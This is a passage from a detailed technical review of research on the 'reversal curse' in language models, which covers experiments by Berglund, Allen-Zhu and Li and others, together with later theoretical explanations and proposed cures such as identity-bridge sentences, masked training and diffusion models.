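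The loss in the second stage gives the model no reason to treat the tags differently, because no question there depends on a definition. One explanation starts from the gradients. Let *g*<sub>d</sub> be the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the loss on a definition fastest, and *g*<sub>q</sub> the same for *L*<sub>q</sub>, the loss on a question about the same alias. Training on the definition moves the weights the opposite way, against *g*<sub>d</sub>, so a small step of size η changes the loss on the question to approximately

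$$L_q(\theta-\eta\,g_d)\;\approx\;L_q(\theta)-\eta\,g_d^{\top}g_q$$

where θ stands for the weights. As with influence functions, the more the two directions agree, the more training on the definition helps with the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the angle for the new definitions in a model that had been through only the first stage. The gradients agreed more when the definition had the reliable tag, so the difference was in place before the model had trained on any of the new definitions.

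It is less clear why the first stage has this effect. Training normally uses small random batches of examples, and earlier theoretical work suggests that this favours weights at which the gradients of different examples agree. Consistent with that theory, the effect of the tags shrank as the batches grew and nearly disappeared when each step used all the data. But accuracy fell generally in those runs, so the researchers do not consider the question settled.

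Krasheninnikov and colleagues also considered whether the model looks up a definition's tag when it answers a question. This is unlikely, because in the standard setup a simple classifier they trained to read the tag from the model's activations during the answer failed. Another interpretation is that the tags come to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". They find this insightful but do not accept it as an explanation, because it doesn't seem "sufficient to have predicted our results in advance". A model that had learned those meanings could still have kept learning equally well from both kinds of definition.

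None of these ideas neatly explains why, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers write that they are unsure how to explain this.

### How the reversal failure turned up

Neither group says it predicted its main result. Berglund and colleagues write that the models succeeded at acting on descriptions "to our surprise". Krasheninnikov and colleagues make one forecast, that implicit meta-learning will become more common as models and datasets grow, but they don't say by how much.

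Both groups also found that word order affected their results. In the tag experiments, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried all six orders of tag, alias and name. When the alias came after the name, asking for the name behind an alias was a reverse query. The model did very poorly on these questions, and the reliable tag gave no advantage.

Berglund and colleagues had found that a model fine-tuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not produce Smith's name when given "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". They mention this failure in their list of limitations, call it the Curse of Reversal, and cite a manuscript in preparation. Because they already had the result, the passage is not a prediction.

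They took the failure as a reason to include facts in more than one order, much as developers of image models add mirrored copies of their pictures. In his talk, Evans used the failure to explain why the chatbot experiments had needed rewordings, saying that a model won't really internalize a fact unless it appears in multiple orders. That is probably only part of the reason, because the descriptions quoted in the paper already put the chatbot's name before its habit, as the one-step test required, yet 300 copies of one description had no clear effect. Repetition itself may be a problem, since a model can predict 300 identical sentences by memorizing one string of words.

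In the discussion under *Paper on measuring situational awareness in LLMs*, an author guessed that repeating about 20 of the best rewordings would work better than using 300 different ones, but was not confident. The follow-up experiments did not test this. Another commenter pointed out that the reversal curse resembled the one-way edits Thibodeau had described in 2022. The authors agreed that it was connected to research on editing, though they were not sure the connection applied to those particular results, and said a paper on the curse would be out soon.

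## September 2023: the reversal curse experiments

Berglund and colleagues released *The Reversal Curse* later that month and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They wanted to know how far the failure went. It is hard to show that models cannot do something, because an untried training method might work. So they gave the models every kind of help they could think of, except showing them a fact in the order being tested.

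### Invented celebrities

In the main experiment, the researchers had GPT-4 make up people who do not exist, each with a name and a description. Daphne Barrington, for example, became the director of "A Journey Through Time". Each description was supposed to fit only one person. The researchers then divided these facts at random into three groups of 30:

- name-first facts, in which the name always came before the description;
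- description-first facts, in which it always came after;
- two-way facts, which appeared in both orders, but in separate documents.

The researchers included the two-way facts as evidence for the models that facts of this kind can occur in either order, and did not test them. Rewording had helped in the chatbot experiments, so every fact appeared in 30 wordings per order, which made 3,600 documents of about a sentence each. The loss covered the whole sentence, including any name at the beginning.

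Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3 on these documents and tested each fact with ten new prompts in each direction. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. The table gives the results for the largest model and for a later run with the smallest model. The later run used 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per group and 100 wordings of each fact.

| Model | Order in training | Same direction | Reverse direction |
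|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3, 350 million weights, larger dataset | Name first | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3, 350 million weights, larger dataset | Description first | 99.9% | 0.0% |

The forward scores for name-first facts are low partly because the scoring required a word-for-word match, which is less likely for a whole description than for a name. The reverse scores for description-first facts are hard to interpret for the same reason. The reverse scores for name-first facts are the clearest evidence, because the right answer is just a name. Guessing at random among the 30 names would have scored about 3%. The models probably did worse because fine-tuning had also trained them to write 60 other names after descriptions, all of them wrong here.

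A model that scores zero may still have learned something, since training could make it ten times more likely to write "Daphne Barrington" after her description without making that name its first choice. So the researchers also compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random wrong name, in three fine-tuned models of each size. In one of the largest models, the averages were −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the wrong one, or roughly one chance in 35,000 and one in 29,000. None of the 12 models showed a statistically significant difference, and in 11 of them the wrong name was slightly more likely.

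With only 30 facts, this test could have missed a small effect. Judging by the published p-values, a single model's result would typically have been significant only if the right name was at least about three times as likely as the wrong one. But forward training had raised the rate at which models answered with other invented names from almost zero to 97%, so any effect this test missed was tiny by comparison.

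### Attempts to get the reverse direction

The researchers trained the smallest GPT-3 model with 20 combinations of learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and batch size, and did a similar search with the 7-billion-weight version of Llama-1, a family of models from Meta. Accuracy on reversed facts stayed near zero throughout, and larger GPT-3 models did no better than small ones.

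They also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short sequence of artificial inputs placed before the prompt. They used it to teach Llama-1 a single fact about Daphne Barrington in 30 wordings. After training, the loss on her name was about the same whether it followed her own description or someone else's.

Another experiment used instructions instead of facts. The researchers collected 1,100 questions with set answers, such as a question about a favourite childhood book with the answer "Charlotte's Web". In one dataset, each instruction gave the question first and then the answer to use. In the other, the answer came first (answer with "Charlotte's Web" when you see this question). Both datasets also contained 1,000 of the questions followed directly by their answers, as examples of how to carry out the instructions. The researchers used the other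 100 questions for testing.

Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights scored above 80% when the instructions had put the question first, and below 7% when they had put the answer first. Berglund and colleagues attribute the low scores to chance, because an answer learned for one question sometimes fits another. With answer-first instructions, accuracy kept fluctuating between 0 and 7% during training. The thousand examples taught the models to follow an instruction only if it put the question before the answer.

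### Celebrities and their parents

The most widely quoted result comes from a test on real people. The researchers took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name each one's mother and father. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent. Since a parent can have several children, they asked ten times and counted a success if the celebrity came up at least once. GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

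The two percentages have different denominators. The 79% is out of all the parents the researchers asked about, while the 33% is out of only the pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly. Its forward score on those pairs is therefore 100%. Choosing pairs this way favours the forward direction, because it excludes any pair that GPT-4 could recall only from parent to child.

A more serious weakness is that GPT-4's training data is unknown. Berglund and colleagues suspect that text naming the parent first is rarer, and they call their conclusions from this experiment tentative. Other differences between the two questions could also matter. A commenter on their online announcement pointed out that "Tom Cruise" nearly always means the actor, whereas no Mary Lee Pfeiffer is famous in her own right. Answering the reverse question would require checking whether anyone with that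 name has a famous child.

GPT-4 may also have refused some questions it could have answered. OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, and the researchers' prompt showed "I don't know" as an acceptable reply. To check, the researchers tested Llama-1 models without such training and directly measured the probability of the correct name. All of these models were much better at naming the parent than the child. Refusals can't explain this gap, though they may account for part of GPT-4's.

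Commenters criticized the Tom Cruise example in particular, because his mother has gone by several names. One of the paper's authors agreed that it was a poor choice and said the team had not known about the problem when they published. An author recommended that anyone trying the test use lesser-known celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents'.

In an apparent counterexample, someone fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on invented facts about Tom Cruise and reported that it could then answer questions in the reverse direction. The authors replied that training on a single name may make the model write "Tom Cruise" more often, whatever the question. Their own experiment guards against this by comparing the right name with other names from the same training data.

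### Models trained from scratch

One commenter argued that fine-tuning itself might be the problem, because it has to overcome what a model learned in pretraining, including that Daphne Barrington is nobody in particular. He predicted that order would matter less, and maybe not at all, if the invented facts were part of pretraining, but only for very strong models, the size of GPT-3 or larger.

Within days of the paper's release, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) described what happens when models learn such facts in pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. It always started with the name, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

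For half of these people, the models also trained on questions and answers in which the question gave some of the details and asked for the name. The test asked the same kinds of question about the other half, whose biographies were in the training data but whose questions were not. The models had therefore trained on many reverse questions before the test. The easiest version gave all six details and asked only for the first name, which was one of 400.

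Accuracy on the reverse questions was almost zero, whether the questions came after the biographies in training or were mixed with them. Varying the wording of the biographies and shuffling their sentences did not help, although models trained this way answered forward questions with over 96% accuracy. Some reverse questions gave only a birth date, which several people might share, but with 67,200 possible dates for 100,000 people, a model that could identify people from their birth dates would still have scored well above zero.

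When Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies so that some of the details came before the name, accuracy improved. They point out that a question about such a biography is no longer really a reverse question, but the comparison still shows that the models could learn to answer questions of this form and that their accuracy depended on the order of the training text.

The models failed even when the name came after the detail in the text. In one version of the data, every sentence began with the full name, so the birth date was usually followed by "Anya Briar Forger" at the start of the next sentence. A *Reversal Curse* author had argued in the online discussion that the curse would not apply to such text, because it presents a fact in both orders. The models probably failed because the name had already appeared at the beginning of the biography, so they could copy it from there without using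 the date.

In a later version of the study, Allen-Zhu and Li used up to 5 million invented people and models about 5.5 times larger, and the results were almost identical. The study shows that the curse isn't limited to fine-tuning, but it doesn't settle the commenter's prediction about very strong models, because even the larger models were much smaller than the largest GPT-3. Allen-Zhu and Li are less cautious, writing that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period."

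Some evidence also comes from a much larger model, GPT-4. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. GPT-4's training data is unknown here too, but there is little doubt about the order of the sentences in a novel, so this is a cleaner example than the celebrity experiment.

*Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) describes a test on real facts from Wikidata, a public database. The researchers trained models on facts whose inverses were not in the training set. As the models memorized more facts, their accuracy on questions about the inverses hardly rose.

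Allen-Zhu and Li presented their work inside Meta on 19 July 2023, two months before *The Reversal Curse* came out. They had evidently found the failure independently, in a project on what models can do with stored facts. They were reporting a result they already had, so their work counts as another discovery of the curse rather than a prediction of it.

### What a model should have learned from ordinary text

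In their 2023 abstract, Berglund and colleagues called the curse "a basic failure of logical deduction". They dropped the phrase from the later abstract, though the introduction still makes a similar claim. If A and B are identical, "B is A" does follow from "A is B". But language models learn to predict what people would write, which isn't always what is true or what logically follows. A model could in principle have made the deduction without showing it in its answers, and Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test for this directly.

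Their main argument is therefore about statistics. Writers vary the order in which they mention things. An article might say that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, and in the next sentence begin "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova…". So if a collection of text contains a fact in one order, it is more likely to contain the same fact in the other order than to contain some random pairing of a description and a name. Let *n* be a name and *d* the description that goes with it, and let *n′* and *d′* be a name and a description paired at random. If "*n* is *d*" occurs in text drawn from a distribution *D*, then

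$$P_D(\text{“}d\text{ is }n\text{”}) > P_D(\text{“}d'\text{ is }n'\text{”})$$

A model that had learned this regularity would assign a higher probability to "B is A" after training on a new "A is B". This would be a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn from text, as the models in Krasheninnikov's tag experiments did. Berglund and colleagues conclude that language models are not good at this kind of meta-learning for word order.

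The argument requires only that reversed facts turn up more often than random pairings, which is hard to dispute even if some sentences can't be reversed.

However, a sensible learner might also have drawn the opposite lesson from the experiment, that most of these facts don't get reversed. One commenter wrote that if thousands of people said "A is B" and nobody ever said "B is A", you would infer that something was going on and that you were probably not supposed to say "B is A". The fine-tuning data fits this description fairly well. Each name-first fact appeared 30 times in one order and never in the other, and only a third of all the facts appeared in both orders.

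That could justify raising the probability of the right name only slightly, but it hardly justifies not raising it at all. When a prompt gives Daphne Barrington's description and asks who she is, the answer has to include some name, and hers is a better guess than an unrelated person's.

### What "is" means, and other objections

Several commenters objected that "A is B" often can't be reversed. One found that his last ten tweets containing the construction used "is" in ten different senses, and he thought a model would be wrong to treat "A is B" and "B is A" as identical. Even when a reversal is valid, recognizing this takes knowledge of the world. A person who reads that somebody is the composer of a work can reverse the sentence because they know what composers are, and perhaps not because they have any general rule about "is".

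The authors replied that their invented descriptions each pick out one person, so the reversal is valid in the cases they tested. They also argued that the right name should become at least somewhat more likely even if the model were unsure what "is" meant, because even a relation that can't be reversed gives a reason to associate the two things. After "A mothered B", sentences such as "B knows A" become more likely. The translation results of Grosse and colleagues show the same asymmetry without depending on "is", and so does the experiment with instructions, where both orders gave the model the same instruction.

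The objector who had pressed this point hardest was not persuaded that people reverse sentences by a general rule. But he said he was surprised in the sense that, if asked beforehand, he would probably have guessed that language models could do these reversals.

Others pointed out that models easily reverse facts given in the prompt, and concluded that the fault lay in training, not in the model's ability to reason. One commenter found that GPT-4 could usually name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if he told it to start by listing celebrities and their mothers. The list puts the fact into the text in the order GPT-4 learned it, and GPT-4 can then reverse it. Allen-Zhu and Li saw something similar when GPT-4 was asked for the Bible verse before a given one. It wrote down the given verse's number, subtracted one and recited the verse with that number.

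*The Reversal Curse* also reports that models could reverse its invented facts when the facts were given in the prompt. The failure after training must therefore come from what training writes into the weights or from how the model retrieves it.

Another objection was that the curse hardly matters because nobody asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. If people did care, the argument went, the reversed fact would appear in the training text and models would learn it. One author agreed that facts people care about tend to appear in both orders, but he thought the curse could still matter for research, where an important fact may be too new or too little appreciated for many people to have written about it.

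After the paper came out, readers disagreed about whether the result was surprising. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, called it "pretty unsurprising", arguing that a model that looks up B when given A needs a separate entry to look up A when given B. Another commenter wrote that he would have confidently predicted the opposite result for the largest models.

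## 2023 to 2026: explanations of the reversal failure and the cures they predicted

Nanda explained why the reversal failure did not surprise him in a thread on 24 September 2023, within days of the paper's release. His explanation came after the result, but it described in detail how a network might store "A is B", and several later accounts make parts of his argument precise. Those accounts also led to proposed cures, which test them better than the original failure does, because two accounts can explain the same failure but imply different cures.

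### Reading a name and writing a name

Nanda started from what a transformer has to compute to get from Tom Cruise to his mother:

1. Recognize the name. "Tom" and "Cruise" are separate tokens, but the look-up has to happen at a single position. An early attention layer therefore copies the information that the previous token was "Tom" to the position of "Cruise".
2. Look up the answer. A unit in a feed-forward layer becomes active only if the current token is "Cruise" and the previous one was "Tom". Its output amounts to "write Mary now, then Lee, then Pfeiffer".
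3. Write the answer. "Mary" goes straight to the model's output, and late attention layers carry "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" to the positions where the model will need them.

The reverse question needs a different feed-forward unit, one that detects "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and outputs "Tom" and then "Cruise". The forward look-up uses a unit's input weights to detect Tom Cruise's name, while the reverse look-up uses a unit's output weights to produce it. Training on the forward sentence strengthens the forward look-up, but on Nanda's account it provides no gradient to build the reverse one, which uses other weights.

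The key-value formula for feed-forward layers did not specify which pairs training would store in them. Nanda's argument gives a reason to expect only the forward pair. It also explains why models can reverse a fact in the prompt, where they can find the subject of the earlier sentence and copy it. This copying works for any name, while an entry in the weights works only for the name it was built for.

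Nanda's explanation was an intuition about a plausible circuit that he hadn't measured. If a network represented a name the same way when reading and writing it, changing one look-up could affect the other. He couldn't think of a fix, and he found it odd to expect symmetry from a network in which information flows one way.

### Proofs for very small models

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved a version of the argument for two simplified models. The first reads one token and predicts the next. Each token has a fixed random vector of *d* numbers. If *x* is the vector of the token the model reads and *y* the vector of a possible next token, the model gives *y* the score

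$$\ell(y\mid x)=x^{\top}\Theta\,y$$

Training changes only Θ, a *d*-by-*d* matrix of weights. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. The reverse prediction uses the same matrix, but its score is $y^{\top}\Theta x$.

The effect of one training step follows from the gradient. A step of size η on "*x*, then *y*" changes the weights by

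$$\Delta\Theta=\eta\,x\,(y-\bar v)^{\top}$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The forward score rises by roughly η(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current probability of *y*. The reverse score changes by

$$y^{\top}\Delta\Theta\,x=\eta\,(y^{\top}x)\,\big((y-\bar v)^{\top}x\big)$$

Two random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles, so $y^{\top}x$ is close to zero and the reverse score hardly moves.

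In the formal result, the model trains on many pairs in both orders and on one pair in a single order. Let *L* be the training loss, *L*<sub>rev</sub> the loss on the missing reversal, Θ<sub>0</sub> the weights at the start and Θ<sub>t</sub> the weights at time *t*. Then, with high probability,

$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{rev}}(\Theta_t)}{L_{\mathrm{rev}}(\Theta_0)}\;\ge\;\left(\frac{L(\Theta_t)}{L(\Theta_0)}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

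The number ε can be arbitrarily close to zero if *d* is large enough. With ε = 0.01, training that cuts the loss to a thousandth of its starting value leaves the reverse loss at no less than 93% of its starting value. The pairs in both orders don't help, just as they didn't help the models of Berglund and colleagues.

The second model is a one-layer transformer that trains on three-token sentences, "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. Its predictions depend on a matrix *Y* with one row and one column for each of the *M* tokens in the vocabulary. If the model reads the entity *x*<sub>1</sub> and the relation *x*<sub>2</sub>, the probability of the answer *z* is

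$$p(z\mid x_1,x_2)=\frac{\exp(Y_{x_1,z})}{\sum_{z'}\exp(Y_{x_1,z'})}$$

where *z′* runs over the whole vocabulary. All entries of *Y* start at zero. Training on "A → B" raises the entry in row A and column B. If B never comes first in a training sentence, its row stays at zero. The forward probability therefore approaches one, while the reverse probability never exceeds 1/*M*, the rate for blind guessing.

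The right-hand side of this formula does not contain *x*<sub>2</sub>, so the simplified model does not use the relation, and no training data could have taught it that one arrow is the inverse of the other. The proof therefore leaves open whether a larger network could learn to reverse facts. Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but on the 60 missing reversals it did no better than a uniform guess.

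The same mathematics also implies that after training on "A → B" and "B → C" in separate sentences, the one-layer model cannot go directly from A to C and has to write B first. Larger models can sometimes skip that step, as GPT-3's German answers for "Latent's AI assistant" had already shown.

### Adding sentences that contain no information

Zhu and colleagues concluded that a model "might need to see B following A in the same sequence" before it can predict B from A. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found an exception. They proved that adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge, lets a one-layer transformer reverse facts it has seen in only one order.

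In their model, a question consists of an entity *s* and a relation *r*, with vectors *z<sub>s</sub>* and *z<sub>r</sub>*. The model attends equally to both, and its scores for all possible answers are

$$\tfrac12\,W z_s+\tfrac12\,W z_r,\qquad W=W_O W_V^{\top}$$

Training adjusts only two matrices, *W*<sub>O</sub> and *W*<sub>V</sub>. The entry of *W* in row *y* and column *s* measures how strongly the input *s* supports the output *y*. Ma and colleagues set the vector of the reverse relation to the negative of the forward one, so "wife" is minus "husband", and set the vector of the identity relation to zero. These choices build in some knowledge of what the relations mean, and Ma and colleagues justify them by citing similar patterns in the word vectors that real models learn.

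The margin *h* is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. Earlier theory shows that gradient descent in such a model tends towards a particular *W*. Among all matrices that give every training example a margin of at least 1, it has the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and tends to be small for matrices with a simple structure. Let *b* be the entity in a reverse question, *r*<sub>−</sub> the reverse relation and *a* any wrong name from the group that contains the right answer. If the model has trained only on forward facts, then

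$$h_{[b,\,r_-],\,a}(W)=0$$

The right name scores the same as all the wrong ones, much as Daphne Barrington's name scored no higher than the names of other invented celebrities. When the identity sentences are added, the right name scores higher than the wrong ones.

A two-by-two case shows why. Let the columns stand for reading A and reading B, and the rows for writing A and writing B. Suppose the training data fixes some entries at 1, and *q* is the entry for the reverse fact, reading B and writing A:

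$$\text{forward only: }\begin{pmatrix}0&q\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{with identities: }\begin{pmatrix}1&q\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The nuclear norm of the first matrix is 1 + |*q*|, which is smallest at *q* = 0, so minimizing the norm leaves the reverse fact out. For the second matrix, the norm falls from about 2.24 at *q* = 0 to 2 at *q* = 1, because filling in the reverse fact makes the two rows identical and the matrix simpler.

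Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 100 randomly matched couples. The sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work here. The model never learned to reverse the facts, and when asked for Bob's wife it answered "Bob" about 60% of the time. A different wording did work:

- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times;
- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice";
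- "The name of Bob is Bob".

None of these sentences puts Bob before Alice, yet accuracy on "The wife of Bob is" rose to nearly 50%, from 0% with training on the forward facts alone. The results for parents and children were similar.

This result only partly supports the theory, which treats the two wordings as equivalent and so wrongly predicted that the first would succeed. The theory also doesn't explain why the length of the names matters so much. Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers, but 10% for three-token names. The effect of weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, fits the theory better, because the theory relies on a preference for a small norm. Accuracy rose from 12% at a weight decay of 0.15 to 55% at 0.30, then fell to 33% at 0.45.

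Even so, the experiment is evidence against the strongest reading of Nanda's argument, which is that training can't build the reverse look-up unless the text contains the reverse order. Whether training builds it depends on what else the same weights have to store. The usual failure is still unsurprising on either view, because ordinary text rarely contains sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice".

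### Predicting the words in a different order

Another account starts from the training objective and says nothing about circuits. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, begin with the rule for the probability of two tokens *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> occurring together:

$$p(x_1,x_2)=p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)=p(x_2)\,p(x_1\mid x_2)$$

The probability of a text of *D* tokens can be correctly split into factors in *D*! ways, one for each order in which a model could predict the tokens. Left-to-right training uses only one of these factorizations. It can make *p*(*x*<sub>2</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>) accurate and leave *p*(*x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub>) badly wrong, because nothing forces the network's predictions in the two directions to be consistent. Kitouni and colleagues call this the factorization curse and treat the reversal curse as a special case.

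So far the factorization account mostly restates the failure, because its equation describes a consistent model and doesn't predict how inconsistent a trained one will be. The account is more useful for choosing among cures. Olga Golovneva and colleagues (2024) had proposed training on text in both directions, and Qingyan Guo and colleagues (2024) had proposed changing the order of larger units of meaning. The account predicts that reversing every token should fail if names have more than one token, because the reversed text contains "Barrington Daphne" and an ordinary answer has to begin with "Daphne". Reversal should work if it keeps each name intact.

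Kitouni and colleagues tested this on invented pairs of two-token strings, adapted from a task by Golovneva's group, and on biographies of 10,000 invented people. They also tried BERT's masked training, which hides a fixed share of the text, so a long name may never be hidden completely. Their alternative hides a random share each time, from nothing to everything, so the model has to make predictions in every possible order.

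| Training | Pairs, forward | Pairs, reverse | Birth date from name | Name from birth date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Left to right, plus copies with every token reversed | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Masking, fixed share | 21% | 22% | 8% | – |
| Masking, random share | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |

Reversing whole names instead of tokens solved the task with pairs. In a harder task, each fact linked three entities in a chain, and the model had to name the one before or after the middle one. The model named the entity on the wrong side 44% of the time when no marker showed which texts were reversed, but it scored 100% in both directions with a marker. A model that trains on unmarked reversed text may learn that every relation works both ways, as BERT did in 2020.

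The failure of token reversal is the most informative of these results because it shows that more training in the other direction is not a cure if the tokens come in the wrong order. Success with intact names is weaker evidence, since nearly every account would predict that a model learns "B is A" from text that says "B is A". The look-up argument, for example, treats that text as a second entry.

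Adding inferences to the training text also doesn't teach models to reverse other facts. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained a model on facts about a set of invented categories, along with inferences from those facts, including some reversals. This helped the model with reversals in the same set that had been left out of the training text. On a second set, which had no added inferences, the model did no better than one trained only on the original facts.

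### Why hidden words help

In April 2026, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared ordinary training with two forms of masked training. One was BERT's method. The other, for left-to-right models, puts a gapped copy of the sentence before the complete one, so the model reads "[gap] is B" and then has to write "A is B". In both cases, the models also saw many other facts in both orders.

On invented celebrities, BERT's method reached 86.4% accuracy in the reverse direction, and the left-to-right version reached 45.0%. The two methods scored 60.2% and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words, and 100% and 99.5% on a simple artificial task. All of these scores fell to 0% when the researchers never hid A, so that the model never had to infer it. BERT's method did much better here than fixed-share masking did for Kitouni and colleagues, so its weakness in their tests does not seem to be general.

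At first sight, masking has an obvious advantage, because the model practises predicting A from B. But it practises on "[gap] is B", where B comes after the gap, and the reverse question is "B is [gap]". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* examines why the practice carries over. Masked diffusion models write text by filling in gaps in any order, and they train with random shares of hidden tokens. In a one-layer version, the presence of B at position *j* adds the following amount to the score of A at a gap in position *i*:

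$$\alpha_{i,j}\,E_{A,B}$$

The number *E*<sub>A,B</sub> measures how strongly B counts as evidence for A, wherever B appears. The attention weight α<sub>i,j</sub> is the share of the gap's attention that goes to B, and it can depend on their positions. Training on "[gap] is B" raises *E*<sub>A,B</sub>, and filling the gap in "B is [gap]" uses the same *E*<sub>A,B</sub> with a different attention weight.

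The gradients show the connection directly. Let **p**<sub>fwd</sub> and **p**<sub>rev</sub> be the model's predicted probabilities for all tokens in the two sentences, and **e**<sub>A</sub> a vector with a one for A and zeros elsewhere. With respect to all the evidence that B provides, the two losses have gradients *g*<sub>fwd</sub> and *g*<sub>rev</sub> with the inner product

$$g_{\mathrm{fwd}}^{\top}g_{\mathrm{rev}}=\alpha_{\mathrm{fwd}}\,\alpha_{\mathrm{rev}}\,(\mathbf p_{\mathrm{fwd}}-\mathbf e_A)^{\top}(\mathbf p_{\mathrm{rev}}-\mathbf e_A)>0$$

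where α<sub>fwd</sub> and α<sub>rev</sub> are the attention weights on B. Each bracket is negative for A and positive for every other token, so all the products are positive. A small enough step that lowers the forward loss by changing this evidence also lowers the reverse loss.

One-layer models were trained on text in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital, then tested on recovering the lowercase letter when it came after the capital. The diffusion model succeeded in 34% to 56% of cases, depending on the length of the text, while a left-to-right model of similar size scored 0%. Both scored about 97% or more in the trained order.

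The theory also implies that reverse accuracy should depend on how a model encodes word order. If the model adds position information to each token's vector, the evidence from B changes with B's position and carries over less well, whereas the evidence stays the same if position affects only attention. In texts of ten tokens, the first method gave 11.5% reverse accuracy. Two methods of the second kind, the widely used RoPE and ALiBi, gave 43.1% and 99.8%. In theory, ALiBi also makes the attention scores in the two orders agree most closely. This is a more demanding test than the comparison with left-to-right models, because all three models had the same training objective.

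In LLaDA, a large diffusion model, the probability of the correct reverse answer also rose steadily during fine-tuning on forward sentences, but stayed below the forward probability. The one-layer theory doesn't cover how a model learns which relations have an inverse, or when it will reverse facts it shouldn't.

### One concept or two entries

In April 2025, Wang and Sun proposed a different diagnosis in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* The binding problem, a long-standing question in cognitive science and neuroscience, is how a brain or network ties separate pieces of information into one concept. Wang and Sun suggest that transformers do this badly in two ways. A transformer's representations of a concept are inconsistent, so it may represent the same person differently as the subject of a sentence and as the answer to a question. The representations are also entangled, so different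 concepts interfere with one another.

The first point is close to Nanda's distinction between reading and writing a name, but Wang and Sun treat it as a defect that a better design could remove. They built a model on a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which learns to predict internal representations. They report that it is the first to overcome the curse without special training data or masking that lets the model use later words. Adding memory layers that keep concepts separate improved the model further.

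Coda-Forno and colleagues checked whether their masked models had a single representation of each fact, as one might expect of a cured model if inconsistent concepts cause the failure. They recorded the activity of the feed-forward layers as the model was about to fill in the answer, and found that the activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse. In the models trained with BERT's method, the reverse looked much like an unrelated fact.

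The two could still be related by a fixed transformation, such as adding the same vector each time. Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the activity for each reversed fact from that for the original, and trained a simple classifier to tell these differences from differences between separate facts. In the left-to-right models with masking, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from unrelated facts. In the other models, it mainly confused reversals with facts about the same entity. They conclude that both kinds of model probably store the two directions as separate entries.

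One weakness of the measurements is that they were taken just before the model writes B in one case and A in the other, and different answers need different activity even if the model draws on one shared memory. The classifier would also miss any relation that isn't linear, as the researchers point out. But the finding fits the analysis of diffusion models, in which the evidence A gives for B and the evidence B gives for A are different numbers. Masked training works because the model practises predicting in both directions. On this evidence, a model can learn to answer in both directions without the unified concept that Wang and Sun were looking for, though their diagnosis of ordinary models could still be right.

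### Word order or the meaning of the relation

A model might also fail because it hasn't learned that "father" and "son" are inverses. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) separated this possibility from the effect of word order. Zhu and Liu's group, which is not the one behind the 2024 proofs, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented families and friends. For the test families, the training text stated each relation in only one direction, such as "A is the father of B".

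Suppose a model is trained on "A is the father of B." Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, but A still comes before B, as in training. Answering "Who is the father of B?" uses the original relation but requires the opposite order. If the reversal failure came from the meaning of the relation, the first question should be harder.

In fact it was much easier. Under good training conditions, the models answered over 95% of such inverse questions correctly when the order matched. Accuracy was far lower when the order was reversed. Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed the same drop, although they have no separate inverse to learn. Accuracy was almost the same in both directions for people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders. A diffusion model trained on the family data also showed no drop, and was on average about 4% better in the reverse direction.

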